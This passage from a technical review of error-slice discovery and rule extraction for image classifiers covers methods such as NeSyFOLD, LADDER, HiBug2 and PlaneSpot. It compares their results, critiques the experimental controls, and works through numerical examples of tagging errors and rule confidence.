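On average, accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and the share of decisions that used an undesired concept fell from 45% to 19%. The clearest success was with desert roads and streets. One of the original rules predicted "desert road" from a filter named "sky1". After retraining, the only filter that counted in favour of "desert road" was "ground1_road1". Accuracy fell most for bathrooms, bedrooms and kitchens, where the desired and undesired concepts overlapped heavily.

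Some of the corrected rule sets still contain what the method was supposed to remove. With driveways and highways as the alternatives, one corrected rule is

target(X,'desert_road') :- sky2(X).

For desert roads and highways, the first corrected rule predicts "highway" from trees, which the experimenters had marked as undesired. Two later rules predict "highway" when a filter named "road" is inactive. Either the network has learned something odd or the filter names are wrong, and the rules alone are not enough to tell which.

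The drop in fidelity makes the last column harder to trust. The table gives the accuracy of the rules, and the rules match the retrained networks less closely than they matched the original ones. For desert roads and highways, the rules' predictions now differ from the network's on 23% of test images, up from 9%. A network could still use the sky in ways the smaller rule set doesn't capture. Smaller rule sets are also weak evidence that the bias is gone, because Elite BackProp shrank them by more than half without targeting any concept.

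The more important omission is a test on images from another source. Padalkar and colleagues argue that a network that ignores the sky should cope better with photographs taken in other weather or from another angle, and that it could therefore be more accurate on other data even if it is less accurate on the present data. They may be right, but they do not test this. On photographs like the training images, sky may be a perfectly good clue, since a street has buildings where a desert road has open sky. A fair test would use desert roads photographed from above and streets with a wide horizon, and would compare the corrected network with one retrained for the same 50 passes without the extra loss term.

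### Filters trained to be on or off

Much of NeSyFOLD's loss of accuracy comes from converting its filters' graded responses to true or false after training. *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* (Padalkar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) moves this step into training. It assigns a few filters to each class and adds a penalty that pushes those filters towards 1 on images of the class and all other filters towards 0.

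They tried several ways to choose the filters. Assigning them at random worked best, giving an average accuracy of 87% with 17 conditions. Choosing the filters that already responded most strongly to each class gave 86% with 24 conditions.

A second paper from the same year, *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2025), extends the approach to vision transformers. These networks cut an image into patches and exchange information between all of them. As the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) explains, this spreads information across the network and makes separate concepts hard to find. Padalkar and Gupta therefore replace the transformer's final layer with 128 new units in a system they call NeSyViT. One part of the training loss pushes each unit towards 0 or 1, another keeps most units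 at 0, and a third makes images of the same class produce similar patterns across the units. FOLD-SE-M then learns rules over the units.

| Images | On/off filters: accuracy | Fidelity | Size | NeSyViT: accuracy | Rules | Size | Ordinary transformer: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 98% | 98% | 5 | 100% | 2 | 2 | 99% |
| 3 kinds of room | 95% | 95% | 7 | 99% | 3 | 3 | 98% |
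| 5 kinds of room | 75% | 75% | 8 | 98% | 5 | 5 | 90% |
| 10 kinds of room | 61% | 63% | 29 | 94% | 10 | 14 | 76% |
| 43 traffic signs | 95% | 95% | 43 | 98% | 43 | 51 | 99% |

Over all seven data sets, NeSyViT averaged 98% accuracy with about 10 rules and 12 conditions, while the ordinary transformer averaged 93%. The gain of 18 points on ten kinds of room is surprisingly large for a method that discards information, and it probably doesn't come from the rules. The ordinary transformer had only the standard training loss, so a fair comparison would train a transformer with all three of NeSyViT's losses and a normal final layer. Padalkar and Gupta do not report that comparison or a fidelity figure. They also state that NeSyFOLD loses 10.14% accuracy relative to its network, but the gap in accuracy is about 12 points. Their number matches the gap between the network's accuracy and the rules'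 fidelity.

The small rule sets are less useful as explanations. With 43 rules for 43 signs and roughly one unit per class, the rules come close to "this is a stop sign if the stop-sign unit is active". The on/off filters have the same problem, because their training target is the class label. When Padalkar and colleagues removed the ordinary classification loss, the rules were still 79% accurate, so the new penalty alone was training the filters to recognise classes. The filters responded most strongly to sensible objects, such as toilets and sinks for bathrooms. But a filter meant to respond to every bathroom must also respond to bathrooms with no toilet in view, so a name like "toilet" describes it incompletely.

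### Whether the names mean anything

NeSyViT's names are worse than those for convolutional networks. Its rules for three kinds of room are:

target(X,'bedroom') :- bed1(X).
target(X,'bathroom') :- not water_cooler1_tray1_refrigerator1_range1(X).
target(X,'kitchen') :- refrigerator2(X).

An image without a bed or any sign of a kitchen is classified as a bathroom, so a garage would be too. Padalkar and Gupta inspected the three units and found that only the first responded consistently to one concept. They acknowledge that some unit names can mislead. In the rules for ten kinds of room, a unit named "bed2" counts in favour of "waiting room", and a unit named "floor1" is enough to classify an image as "kitchen". These rules are 94% accurate, so the units evidently carry the right information under the wrong names. Padalkar and Gupta plan to try using a language model to name the units.

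A better description of where a unit responds may not explain what causes the response. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied features from sparse autoencoders, which are secondary networks that re-express a layer's activity as a large set of features, only a few of them active at a time. In a vision transformer, the patch where a feature is active is often not the patch that caused the activity, because the patches exchange information. One feature appeared to mark an open mouth, but it also depended on eyes and a nose, so "roaring face" was a better name. Han and colleagues found the responsible patches by tracing each activation back to the image, and confirmed them by inserting patches and measuring the effect on the feature.

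*VisionLogic* (2025) applies a similar check to rules. It turns activations into predicates using a separate threshold for each class, then removes image regions to find which ones each predicate depends on. In a user study, people understood a model's biases better with *VisionLogic* than with two established concept-based explanation methods. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025) also extracts rules from transformers, and allows rules richer than a list of conditions on units.

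Sparse features can still mix concepts. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a sparse autoencoder on a classifier of aircraft types. Several features matched recognisable aircraft parts, but others responded to more than one concept, and the features located those concepts only coarsely.

### From decisions to errors

Like TREPAN's trees, these rules imitate a network's decisions and cannot identify its errors without the true labels. For example, the rule "bathtub and not bed" might apply both to a kitchen that the network has labelled "bathroom" and to hundreds of correctly labelled bathrooms.

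To find out what was different about the kitchen, an engineer could build the same table of zeros and ones from validation images, add the network's predicted label as a column, and replace the class with "wrong" or "right". FOLD-SE-M would then learn error rules such as

error(X) :- predicted_bathroom(X), 54(X), not 12(X).

Fidelity would no longer matter, because the predicted label would come from the network itself. None of the NeSyFOLD, NeSyBiCor or NeSyViT experiments take this step, although it needs little new code.

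This approach needs many errors, but on three kinds of room the network gets only about 180 of 3,000 test images wrong. The 512 filters, each active or inactive, give 523,264 possible pairs of conditions, and some could match those errors by chance. The engineer would therefore have to test the learned rules on new images, as with SliceLine's slices.

An error rule over filters also has two possible explanations. Filter 54 may have responded to a white sink as if it were a bathtub, or the kitchen may have contained a bathtub and the later layers misclassified the scene. Segmentation masks can separate these cases because they show whether a bathtub was there. If the filter caused the error, the network needs more photographs of white sinks, but if the later layers did, retraining them alone may be enough. The engineer could also switch the filter off for the misclassified images and count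 how many labels change, much as Sharma did by suppressing features of the aircraft classifier.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for browsing a text classifier's sparse features. For each feature, it shows example texts and a confusion matrix, a table of true labels against predicted ones, calculated only from the texts that activate the feature. One feature of a news classifier is active on sports statistics. If the model tended to label business reports about football clubs as sports, that feature's matrix could show the errors in a single cell. Each matrix covers only one feature, so finding an error that depends on two features together, such as sports statistics in an article that also mentions share prices, would require adding a rule learner.

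## Language models that name what errors have in common

NeSyFOLD starts with a network's filters and then names them, often incorrectly. A language model can instead start by proposing words for what the misclassified images share, and a program then checks each image against those words.

This approach arose because most photographs and texts come without recorded attributes, and adding them by hand takes a lot of work. For the benchmark that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built for *GH-ESD*, annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors in about 12,000 images to 42 written descriptions and correcting the objects' outlines. By contrast, *HiBug2* uses GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to tag 10,000 images in about half an hour.

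*Domino* was the first slice discovery method to describe its slices in words. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks that place pictures and phrases in a shared space, where a picture is close to captions that fit it. Domino clusters the validation images by their position in this space, their true label and their predicted label. It then takes each cluster's average position, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and describes the cluster with the phrase that best matches the remainder. In 1,235 tests with known weak slices, Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, it ranked the slice's name or a synonym first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice. But the phrase describes a cluster's average, so it may not fit every image in the cluster. Methods of this kind also produce some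 nonsense phrases, such as "a photo of skiing at sandal".

### How LADDER forms and tests a hypothesis

Ghosh, Syed and colleagues developed *LADDER*, which uses a language model to form hypotheses from the differences between cases a classifier gets right and cases it gets wrong. One data set they used, Waterbirds, consists of birds pasted onto backgrounds, with waterbirds mostly on water and landbirds mostly on land.

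LADDER first translates the classifier's internal representation of each image into the CLIP space, using a linear map fitted to the training images. For one class, such as "waterbird", it averages the positions of the images that the classifier got right and subtracts the average for those it got wrong. The result, Δ, points towards whatever the correct images have more of. LADDER then retrieves the 200 captions whose dot product with Δ is highest. (For medical images, it retrieves 100 sentences written in the style of radiology reports.)

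Suppose the space had only two dimensions, "water" and "flying". If the correctly classified waterbirds average (0.8, 0.5) and the misclassified ones average (0.3, 0.4), then Δ is (0.5, 0.1). A caption about a duck on the ocean, at (0.9, 0.1), scores 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46. A caption about a bird flying over a forest, at (0.1, 0.9), scores 0.14.

GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, receives the captions but no images. In the prompt, the experimenters tell it that the captions describe features present in the images the classifier got right and missing from those it got wrong. GPT-4o returns a list of attributes the classifier may depend on, with five sentences for testing each. The experimenters left words such as "water" and "background" out of the prompt because these words would have revealed the answer.

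An image's similarity score for an attribute is the dot product of the image's position and the average position of the five sentences. Images that score too low to count as having the attribute form an error slice if their error rate exceeds that of the whole class by at least 10%. Among waterbirds, the classifier recognised 97.3% of those that scored high enough to count as flying but only 68.6% of the others. Another classifier detected about 98% of collapsed lungs in patients with a chest tube and 31% in patients without one.

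The test is not fully independent of the step that retrieved the captions. LADDER chose the captions by their dot product with Δ. The test score is also a dot product, so the difference between the average scores of correct and wrong images is exactly the dot product of Δ with the test sentences. In the example, the correct waterbirds must score 0.46 higher on average for the duck caption. A hypothesis close to the retrieved captions will therefore usually seem to be confirmed on the images that produced Δ.

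The chest X-ray results suggest that the similarity test exaggerates the gap. Ghosh and colleagues also have separate annotations of chest tubes, and for patients without a tube they report an accuracy of 60.3% before any correction, about twice the 31% from the similarity test. Different test images or cut-offs might explain some of the discrepancy. The classifier does seem to rely on chest tubes, but the annotations give a better measure of how much.

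### Correcting the classifier without attribute labels

LADDER's repair builds on deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only the last layer of a network on a balanced set of validation images. DFR requires someone to label the attribute to be balanced. LADDER instead generates these labels from its similarity scores, converting each score to a probability and treating the attribute as present if the probability exceeds 0.5. It trains a separate last layer for each hypothesis. For a new image, it uses the last layer for the attribute with the highest score.

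That final choice is odd, because the chest-tube layer was supposed to help patients without a chest tube. Such a patient should have a low score for "chest tube", so LADDER will tend to use a layer that it balanced for some other attribute.

The table shows worst-group accuracy, a classifier's accuracy on the group where it does worst. For the medical data sets, this group consists of patients who have the condition but lack the feature the classifier uses as a shortcut. The shortcut is a chest tube in the NIH X-rays and calcifications in the two sets of mammograms, RSNA and VinDr. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the shortcut is gender.

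| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | NIH | RSNA | VinDr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 62.2% | 60.3% | 69.8% | 45.6% |
| LfF | 75.2% | 63.0% | 61.6% | 66.4% | 64.5% |
| JTT | 84.5% | 87.2% | 70.4% | 68.5% | 66.1% |
| CVaRDRO | 85.4% | 83.1% | 71.3% | 71.7% | 67.1% |
| GroupDRO | 87.1% | 88.1% | 71.1% | 72.3% | 67.1% |
| DFR | 88.2% | 87.1% | 70.5% | 71.2% | 68.1% |
| LADDER | 91.4% | 88.9% | 76.2% | 76.4% | 82.5% |

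The other four baselines give more weight to difficult examples or groups during training. LADDER did best on every data set, even though GroupDRO and DFR use attribute labels and LADDER does not. Its lead over the best baseline was 14.4 points on VinDr, 3 to 5 points on three other data sets, and 0.8 points on CelebA, which could be chance.

The large lead on VinDr is weak evidence that a language model can replace a handwritten vocabulary, because GPT-4o worked from a short expert list that already included the right answer. The sentences for mammograms came from templates that a radiologist had helped to write, covering about ten findings such as masses, skin thickening and calcifications.

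All the shortcuts in the table were also well known before the experiment. GPT-4o's training data may have included discussions of chest tubes in X-rays or water behind waterbirds. An unpublished shortcut would be a harder test.

LADDER also depends on the quality of the captions. On Waterbirds, replacing the standard captioning model with GPT-4o raised worst-group accuracy from 91.4% to 93.1%.

### When a description becomes a rule

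"The classifier struggles with birds in unusual surroundings" is readable, but two people could disagree about which photographs it covers. The rule "predicted landbird and water in the background" uses fixed predicates that a program can evaluate on every image. The program can then combine them with "and", "or" and "not", and calculate the rule's support and confidence.

Domino's phrases describe slices it has already found. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), which audits medical image classifiers, also finds slices first and then summarises what their cases share. It defines an error attribute as one where the error rate is much higher among cases that have it than among cases that don't. But checking this definition requires deciding whether each case has the attribute, which makes the attribute a predicate.

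LADDER uses a threshold to turn each attribute into a predicate, but it doesn't search for combinations, so each rule has a single condition. The predicates are most reliable when they come from records. In one experiment, GPT-4o read mammogram metadata instead of captions and proposed age as an attribute. Accuracy differed by 19.5% between patients whose recorded age was 70 or over and the rest.

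HiBug2 produces rules with several conditions. Chen, Zhao and Xu have GPT-4V propose attributes of the main object, the background and the image as a whole. The model compares pairs of images to find differences, and it lists features that could make two similar classes hard to tell apart. Each attribute has a fixed list of tags, including "not visible" where needed, and GPT-4V assigns every image one tag per attribute. HiBug2 then searches the resulting table of images and tags for error-prone combinations, much as SliceLine does.

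The closed lists are important because tags can overlap without them. An earlier version, HiBug, used "young", "teens" and "12" as tags for age, so a photograph of a twelve-year-old could end up in any of three slices.

A generated vocabulary can include predicates a person might not think of. BLIP, a model that matches images with text, tended to mistake black bears for sloth bears when a man-made object, such as a zoo fence, was visible. HiBug2 found this because GPT-4V proposed "is man-made object present" as an attribute.

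HiBug2 also returns too many slices to read. On photographs of five kinds of bear, it found 1,086 three-attribute slices where a small network's accuracy was at least 20 points below average. A slice needs only ten images, and if the network's overall accuracy is 78%, about 5% of random groups of ten would score that low by chance. Many slices also share a cause. When Chen, Zhao and Xu retrained the network on 20 photographs of white, sitting teddy bears, accuracy rose from 50% to 87.5% on that slice and from 84.0% to 86.2% on overlapping slices, but fell from 82.9% to 79.1% on the other slices.

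Their main repair experiment has a random control and separate test data. The scores in the table are accuracy for classification and average precision for the other two tasks, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Before | Random images added | HiBug | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bears | 0.780 | 0.817 | 0.832 | 0.839 |
| Estimating people's poses | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.839 |
| Detecting cars and pedestrians | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.673 | 0.683 |

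For bears, 3.7 of the 5.9 points gained came from adding more images, and only 2.2 from choosing them by slice. For object detection, nearly the whole gain came from the choice of images.

Zhang and colleagues object that combinations of tags cannot express relations, such as one object hiding another. Their system, GH-ESD, keeps each hypothesis as a sentence and uses a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to test whether the sentence fits a marked region. The score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". This score makes the sentence a predicate with degrees of truth, although GH-ESD does not combine sentences by logic.

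GH-ESD keeps a hypothesis only if the detector's error rate rises with this score. The reasoning is that false matches should not produce a steady rise. The program sorts the regions by score, fits a line within each of many short windows, and requires the steepest slope to exceed 0.2. This is a weak requirement if the windows are narrow. Suppose five regions have scores of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, and the detector fails only on the last two. The slope is 30, but five regions could easily show this pattern by chance. Zhang and colleagues also tried requiring a statistically significant rank correlation, which is a stricter test.

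On their benchmark, an average of 73% of the ten top-ranked regions in the best-matching slice belonged to the true slice, compared with 63% for earlier methods. This measure does not penalise a system for also returning false slices. The experimenters also replaced all wrong predictions outside the benchmark's defined slices with the right answers. A real detector would make many such errors, which would make the true slices harder to find.

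### Invented and irrelevant predicates

When language models propose predicates for rules that classify images, they sometimes propose ones that the images cannot satisfy. *Concept-RuleNet* (Sinha, Xiong and colleagues, AAAI 2026) studies this problem. Its rules do not describe errors, but an error-rule learner could get its predicates in the same way.

They compared their system with Symbol-LLM, in which a language model proposes predicates from the class names alone. For basophils, a kind of white blood cell, one of its rules required the "presence of an allergic stimulus", which cannot be seen in a picture of a cell. Other predicates were related to the class but useless for the task. A rule for farmland in satellite images included grazing livestock, and one for dense housing included "high demand for housing".

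In Concept-RuleNet, a vision-language model first describes some of the training images, and the language model then proposes predicates based on those descriptions. This reduced the number of invented predicates by up to 50%. On one set of satellite images, the vision-language model InstructBLIP was 41% accurate by itself, 48% with Symbol-LLM's rules and 57% with Concept-RuleNet's.

Sinha and colleagues also used InstructBLIP to check whether the proposed predicates were present in the images. On the two satellite data sets, Symbol-LLM's predicates averaged a presence score below 0.5. These scores are unreliable, though. InstructBLIP classified only 11.6% of blood cells correctly, slightly worse than random guessing among the eight classes, so its scores for blood cell features are weak evidence. The vision-language models in these tests date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones would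 probably do better.

An invented predicate does little harm to an error rule if the tagging model labels every image "no", because the predicate applies to no images. Occasional false "yes" labels are worse because they give the rule learner a meaningless column that may match some errors by chance.

Tagging models also make mistakes when the predicates are sensible. *When Visual Signals Mislead* (2026) examines cases where a vision-language model names an object correctly but gets its properties wrong, such as calling a denim jacket leather. For colour and state, wrong answers tend to be close calls that moving the threshold for "yes" can correct. For material, the visual signal favours the wrong answer, so moving the threshold doesn't help. A rule about rubber pickup trucks, like the one learned from the Super-CLEVR scenes, would be hard to learn if such a model had to identify the rubber.

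### What a 10% labelling error does to a rule

Chen, Zhao and Xu argue that occasional tagging mistakes are unlikely to matter, because a few wrongly tagged images typically do not change a slice's average performance. That depends on how common the slice is and which images are mistagged.

In the worked example from the first section, the classifier missed 30 of the 40 bicycles that faced north and 5 of the other 60. When a tool got the direction wrong for a random 10% of all the bicycles, the confidence of the rule "bicycle and facing north" fell from 75% to about 65%. The table compares that case with two variations. In one, only 50 of 1,000 bicycles face north, and the classifier's error rate for each group is the same as before. In the other, the classifier misses 35% of bicycles whichever way they face.

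| Bicycles | Direction tags | Tagged "north" | Misclassified | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 100 face north | All correct | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| 40 of 100 face north | 10% wrong, at random | 42 | 27.5 | 65% |
| 50 of 1,000 face north | All correct | 50 | 37.5 | 75% |
| 50 of 1,000 face north | 10% wrong, at random | 140 | 41.7 | 30% |
| Direction is irrelevant | All correct | 40 | 14 | 35% |
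| Direction is irrelevant | 10% wrong, all on misclassified bicycles | 50 | 24 | 48% |

In the original example, an engineer would still notice the slice, but the same tool nearly hides it when north-facing bicycles are rare. The tool finds 45 of the 50 north-facing bicycles but adds 95 that face other ways, so confidence falls to 30%. These false matches would also weaken a repair. If the engineer used the tool to collect more north-facing bicycles from a similar pool, about two thirds of the photographs would show bicycles facing other ways.

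In the last case, the tagging errors create a false slice. Suppose blur causes errors in both the classifier and the tool, and the tool tags ten misclassified bicycles as "north" when they face elsewhere. The error rate is now 48% for bicycles tagged "north" and 22% for the rest, although direction has no effect. Adding more photographs of north-facing bicycles would not solve the problem, because the errors come from blur.

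Random tagging errors are fairly easy to correct for if the engineer knows how common they are. Let N be the true number of north-facing bicycles and E the number of them that the classifier missed. In the first case,

42 = 0.9N + 0.1(100 − N) and 27.5 = 0.9E + 0.1(35 − E),

which gives N = 40 and E = 30, and so the original confidence of 75%. With few images, random variation in the counts would make this estimate much less exact.

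This correction fails when the tool and the classifier make mistakes on the same images. An engineer could test for this by checking the tags by hand for a sample of correctly classified images and a sample of misclassified ones. If the tool is wrong much more often on the misclassified images, the rule may describe the tool's weaknesses rather than the classifier's. Collevati and colleagues avoided the problem by correcting all of GPT-4.1's scene graphs by hand, but that requires much of the manual work that language models were meant to save.

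## How the methods fare at larger scale and against simpler alternatives

The table summarises the seven cases. Where a case includes several experiments, it gives the largest or most fully reported ones.

| Case | Source of the vocabulary | Examples and predicates | Running time | Failures | Human work | Measured repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic rules for vehicles | Scene generator, or GPT-4.1 for photographs | 2,500 scenes with 41 attribute values; 2,200 photographs | 2 seconds to over an hour per run on scenes | Planted | Tune settings, merge 445 rules into 11, correct photograph descriptions | Recall of worst class 80% → 98% |
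| GPS tracks | Extra networks and speed limits | Tracks of 69 people; about 10 conditions | Grows with the square of the number of conditions | Natural, plus two classes left out of training | Choose conditions and the acceptable loss of recall | Accuracy 74.7% → 76.0% |
| Constraints and combined classifiers | Fine and coarse labels, extra networks | 9,444 photographs; at least one condition per coarse label | 2 seconds to 6 minutes to combine six detectors | Natural | Give every training image two labels | Fine-label accuracy 54.4% → 62.4% |
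| Simulated scenes | Simulator settings | 950 images per driving scene; settings such as weather and position | 80 or 400 hours of search, apparently per cluster of failures | Natural | Write scene programs or set up a simulator | Head-pose accuracy 51.0% → 69.7% |
| Tables and text | Columns or words | Up to 192 million rows and 76 million values; 16,000 sentences | 6 seconds to 42 minutes for tables, up to 4 hours for text | Natural | Set the search's options and read the results | F1 for names 0.61 → 0.67 |
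| A network's own filters | 512 filters, named from labelled pixels | 4,000 training images per kind of scene | 50 passes of retraining | Natural | Label pixels, mark concepts as desired or undesired | Decisions using undesired concepts 45% → 19%; accuracy 89% → 87% |
| Language models | Attributes proposed by GPT-4o or GPT-4V | 10,000 images in one tagging run | Half an hour for that run | Known shortcuts and natural errors | Little for photographs; expert templates for mammograms | Accuracy on bears 78.0% → 83.9% |

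Readers cannot use the last column to rank the methods, because the tasks and measures differ. The table does separate some meanings of "scale", which can refer to more examples, more predicates, more kinds of failure at once or a larger classifier. A method that copes with one of these may fail on another.

### More examples and more predicates

SliceLine handles by far the most rows, and the ILP systems handle the fewest. The ILP systems' running time depends on the class and the settings as well as the number of images. On all 2,500 vehicle scenes, Collevati and colleagues report 18 to 71 seconds for Popper and 3 to 40 minutes for FOLD-R++. For the class "urban vehicle", changing one FOLD-R++ setting cut the time from 40 minutes to 9. FastLAS took 20 to 53 minutes in the runs that finished.

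More images help a rule learner only if they include more errors. In the first round of the vehicle experiment, recall for "urban bicycle" was 80%, which means roughly 214 missed bicycles in the validation set. Popper found a matching rule in all three of its runs, FOLD-R++ in all nine, and FastLAS in all six that finished. After the first repair, recall was 94%, which left only about 64 missed bicycles to learn from. In the second round, FOLD-R++ still succeeded in all nine runs, but Popper succeeded in one of three and FastLAS in one of nine.

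Rules are harder to learn for a better classifier because it makes fewer errors to learn from. At an error rate of 10%, 1,000 labelled images contain 100 errors. At 1%, an engineer needs 10,000 labelled images to get the same number.

Adding predicates has the opposite problem, because the number of possible rules grows while the number of errors stays the same. The 512 filters of the network in NeSyFOLD's experiments form 130,816 pairs, and the 2,429 words in the questions about images form 2.9 million pairs. Each extra pair is another chance of a false discovery. SliceLine's 76 million values are less impressive here, because SliceLine discarded nearly all of them at the start.

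### Several weaknesses at once

A deployed classifier probably has many weaknesses, but the vehicle experiments gave the learner only one at a time. Collevati and colleagues deliberately included five rare types, but they learned rules for each class separately, and each weak class contained only one type whose rarity caused problems.

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, tested how the methods fare when a classifier has more weaknesses. Their framework, SpotCheck, generates simple images of squares, circles, rectangles and text that vary in size, colour and texture. A network (ResNet-18) is trained to detect whether an image contains a square. To plant a weakness, the researchers choose a combination of features, such as "a square and a small blue circle", and mislabel every training image that fits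 it. The trained network is then almost always wrong on images that fit the combination and about 99% accurate on the rest. Because the researchers control everything in the images, they know all the weaknesses and can count both those a method misses and those it reports wrongly.

They ran 100 such experiments with one to three planted slices each. A group of images returned by a method matches a planted slice if at least 80% of the group's images come from that slice. The method has found the slice if the matching groups together contain at least 80% of the slice's images. The experimenters then repeated the test on photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, with both thresholds lowered to 50%.

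| Method | Planted slices found, drawn images | False groups, drawn images | Planted slices found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

PlaneSpot, Plumb and colleagues' own method, compresses the classifier's internal representation of each image to two numbers, adds the classifier's confidence score as a third, and clusters the images on all three. Spotlight and Domino also look for clusters, while Barlow grows a decision tree over the features of a second network.

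On drawn images, all four methods found a smaller share of the planted slices and returned more false groups as the number of slices rose from one to three, mainly because they merged separate weaknesses. For example, if a method puts two planted slices of 100 images each into one group, each slice makes up only half of the group, so the method has found neither and has also returned a false group. On photographs, performance also generally fell as the number of weaknesses rose. Earlier benchmarks, including the one made for Domino, had only one planted weakness per classifier, so they could not reveal this problem.

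Narrow slices were also harder to find. In photographs, "elephants with people" was harder to find than "zebras". In drawn images, all four methods had trouble with slices that depended on whether the square was in the upper half of the picture.

The low rates of false groups make the methods look slightly better than they are. Plumb and colleagues left out the experiments where a method found nothing, because their measure has no clear value there. They could not calculate the rate for photographs, since a network trained on real images has weaknesses that nobody planted. When they did try to plant weaknesses, the network learned all the intended ones in only 65 of 90 attempts.

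None of the four methods learns logic rules from named predicates, so the results don't show how an ILP system or SliceLine would do. SpotCheck would be too easy for either if the features were supplied, because eight two-valued features allow only 6,560 conjunctions, and a program could check every one for an accuracy near zero. A fairer test would make the rule learner get its predicates from a tagging model, as it must on ordinary photographs. Real weaknesses are also milder than a slice where the classifier is nearly always wrong. Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that weaknesses planted with wrong labels may differ from natural ones.

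### Rankings that change with the benchmark

Newer comparisons disagree on which method is best. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) used dcbench, the collection of 886 trained classifiers and known weak slices that accompanies Domino. Its own method, MCSD, usually had the highest precision, followed by Domino, Spotlight and PlaneSpot. PlaneSpot, which came first in its makers' benchmark, came last in this one. The two benchmarks differ in their measures and in the kinds of failure they include (dcbench has rare, noisy-label and correlation slices), but in both, the experimenters' own method came first.

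The measures can also favour some kinds of method. Konforti and colleagues used precision at 10 to compare CB-SLICE with Domino, GEORGE, Spotlight, a standard clustering method and HiBug2. For each true slice, this measure takes the best-matching discovered slice and counts how many of its ten top-ranked images belong to the true slice. The clustering methods could return between 2 and 20 slices, while HiBug2, whose search sets its own number, returned 1,086 in the bear experiment.

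A method that returns a longer list of slices has more chances of a lucky match. If a true slice makes up 5% of the images, the best of ten random slices will typically score 0.2, and the best of a thousand will typically score 0.4. A second measure in the same comparison uses the whole matched slice instead of only its top ten images, so luck matters less for large slices. Neither measure penalises a method for the false slices that a person would have to read.

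All of these tests need known slices. *HiBug2* argues that error slices have no ground truth and that the field has no standard way to evaluate them. The alternative is to take the slices a method returns and check whether the classifier does worse on new images from those slices.

### What people conclude from a slice

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, did this with human participants. They trained a ResNet-18 on COCO photographs without planting any failures and looked at images where it missed one of five objects: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of 20 images. Some groups came from Domino, some from PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the network's errors. The students did not know which were which. For each group, they described where they thought the network did badly.

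The experimenters then tested each description by searching for images that fitted it, checking them by hand, and measuring the network's accuracy on up to 40 of them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the object in general. Of the 180 descriptions, 136 had the minimum of 15 matching images needed for the test.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the student's description, out of 20 |
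|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's was not. All four researchers had also worked on PlaneSpot, so this comparison did not favour their own method. People who looked only at random errors were right about a third of the time, a useful baseline for more elaborate methods.

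More surprisingly, a group with an obvious common theme was no more likely to lead to a correct description. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the description, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on Domino or PlaneSpot. Plumb and colleagues explain why with an example. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of images of zebras with people. A method that looks for errors may return only the other 10%. These images share a clear theme and are all misclassified, even though zebras with people are not a weak spot for the classifier.

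People also described the same group differently. The three students who saw each group gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the groups, and three different descriptions for 30%.

Error rules partly avoid both problems. A rule's confidence counts every case that fits, including those the classifier got right, so "zebra and person" would have a confidence of only 10%. The rule also comes with a description, so nobody has to guess what the images share. This is probably the best argument for rules over clusters, though Johnson and colleagues did not test it. People could still misread a rule, for example by taking "facing north" as the cause of the errors. Stan and colleagues found that studies with human subjects are scarce throughout the field of symbolic explanation.

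The study is small, and some of its verdicts are uncertain. With 15 matching images and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is about 13 points, which is large compared with the 20-point threshold. The experimenters also left out 44 descriptions for lack of images, and these may include the rarest groups. But the three conditions kept the same overall order when the experimenters varied the threshold.

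### Detecting errors without rules

If the aim is only to catch errors, the simplest method is to have a person review every prediction for which the classifier's own confidence score is below some threshold. This needs no vocabulary and no learning, but classifiers are often confident when they are wrong.

A second statistical model can adjust the score. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2020), in *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model*, developed a system called RED. It assigns each training case a target of 1 if the classifier was right and 0 if it was wrong. It then subtracts the classifier's confidence score from the target to get a residual,

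r = c − ĉ,

where c is the target and ĉ the confidence score. A Gaussian process, a model that predicts a value from similar past cases, learns to predict r from the input and the classifier's output probabilities. For a new case, RED adds the predicted residual to the confidence score.

Suppose a classifier gives a prediction a confidence score of 0.9, but it was right in only 60% of very similar cases with about the same score. The residuals for those cases average −0.3, so RED lowers the score to about 0.6. If no past case is similar, the predicted residual is close to zero and RED leaves the score almost unchanged. The Gaussian process also returns a variance, which is large when the new case is unlike anything in the training data.

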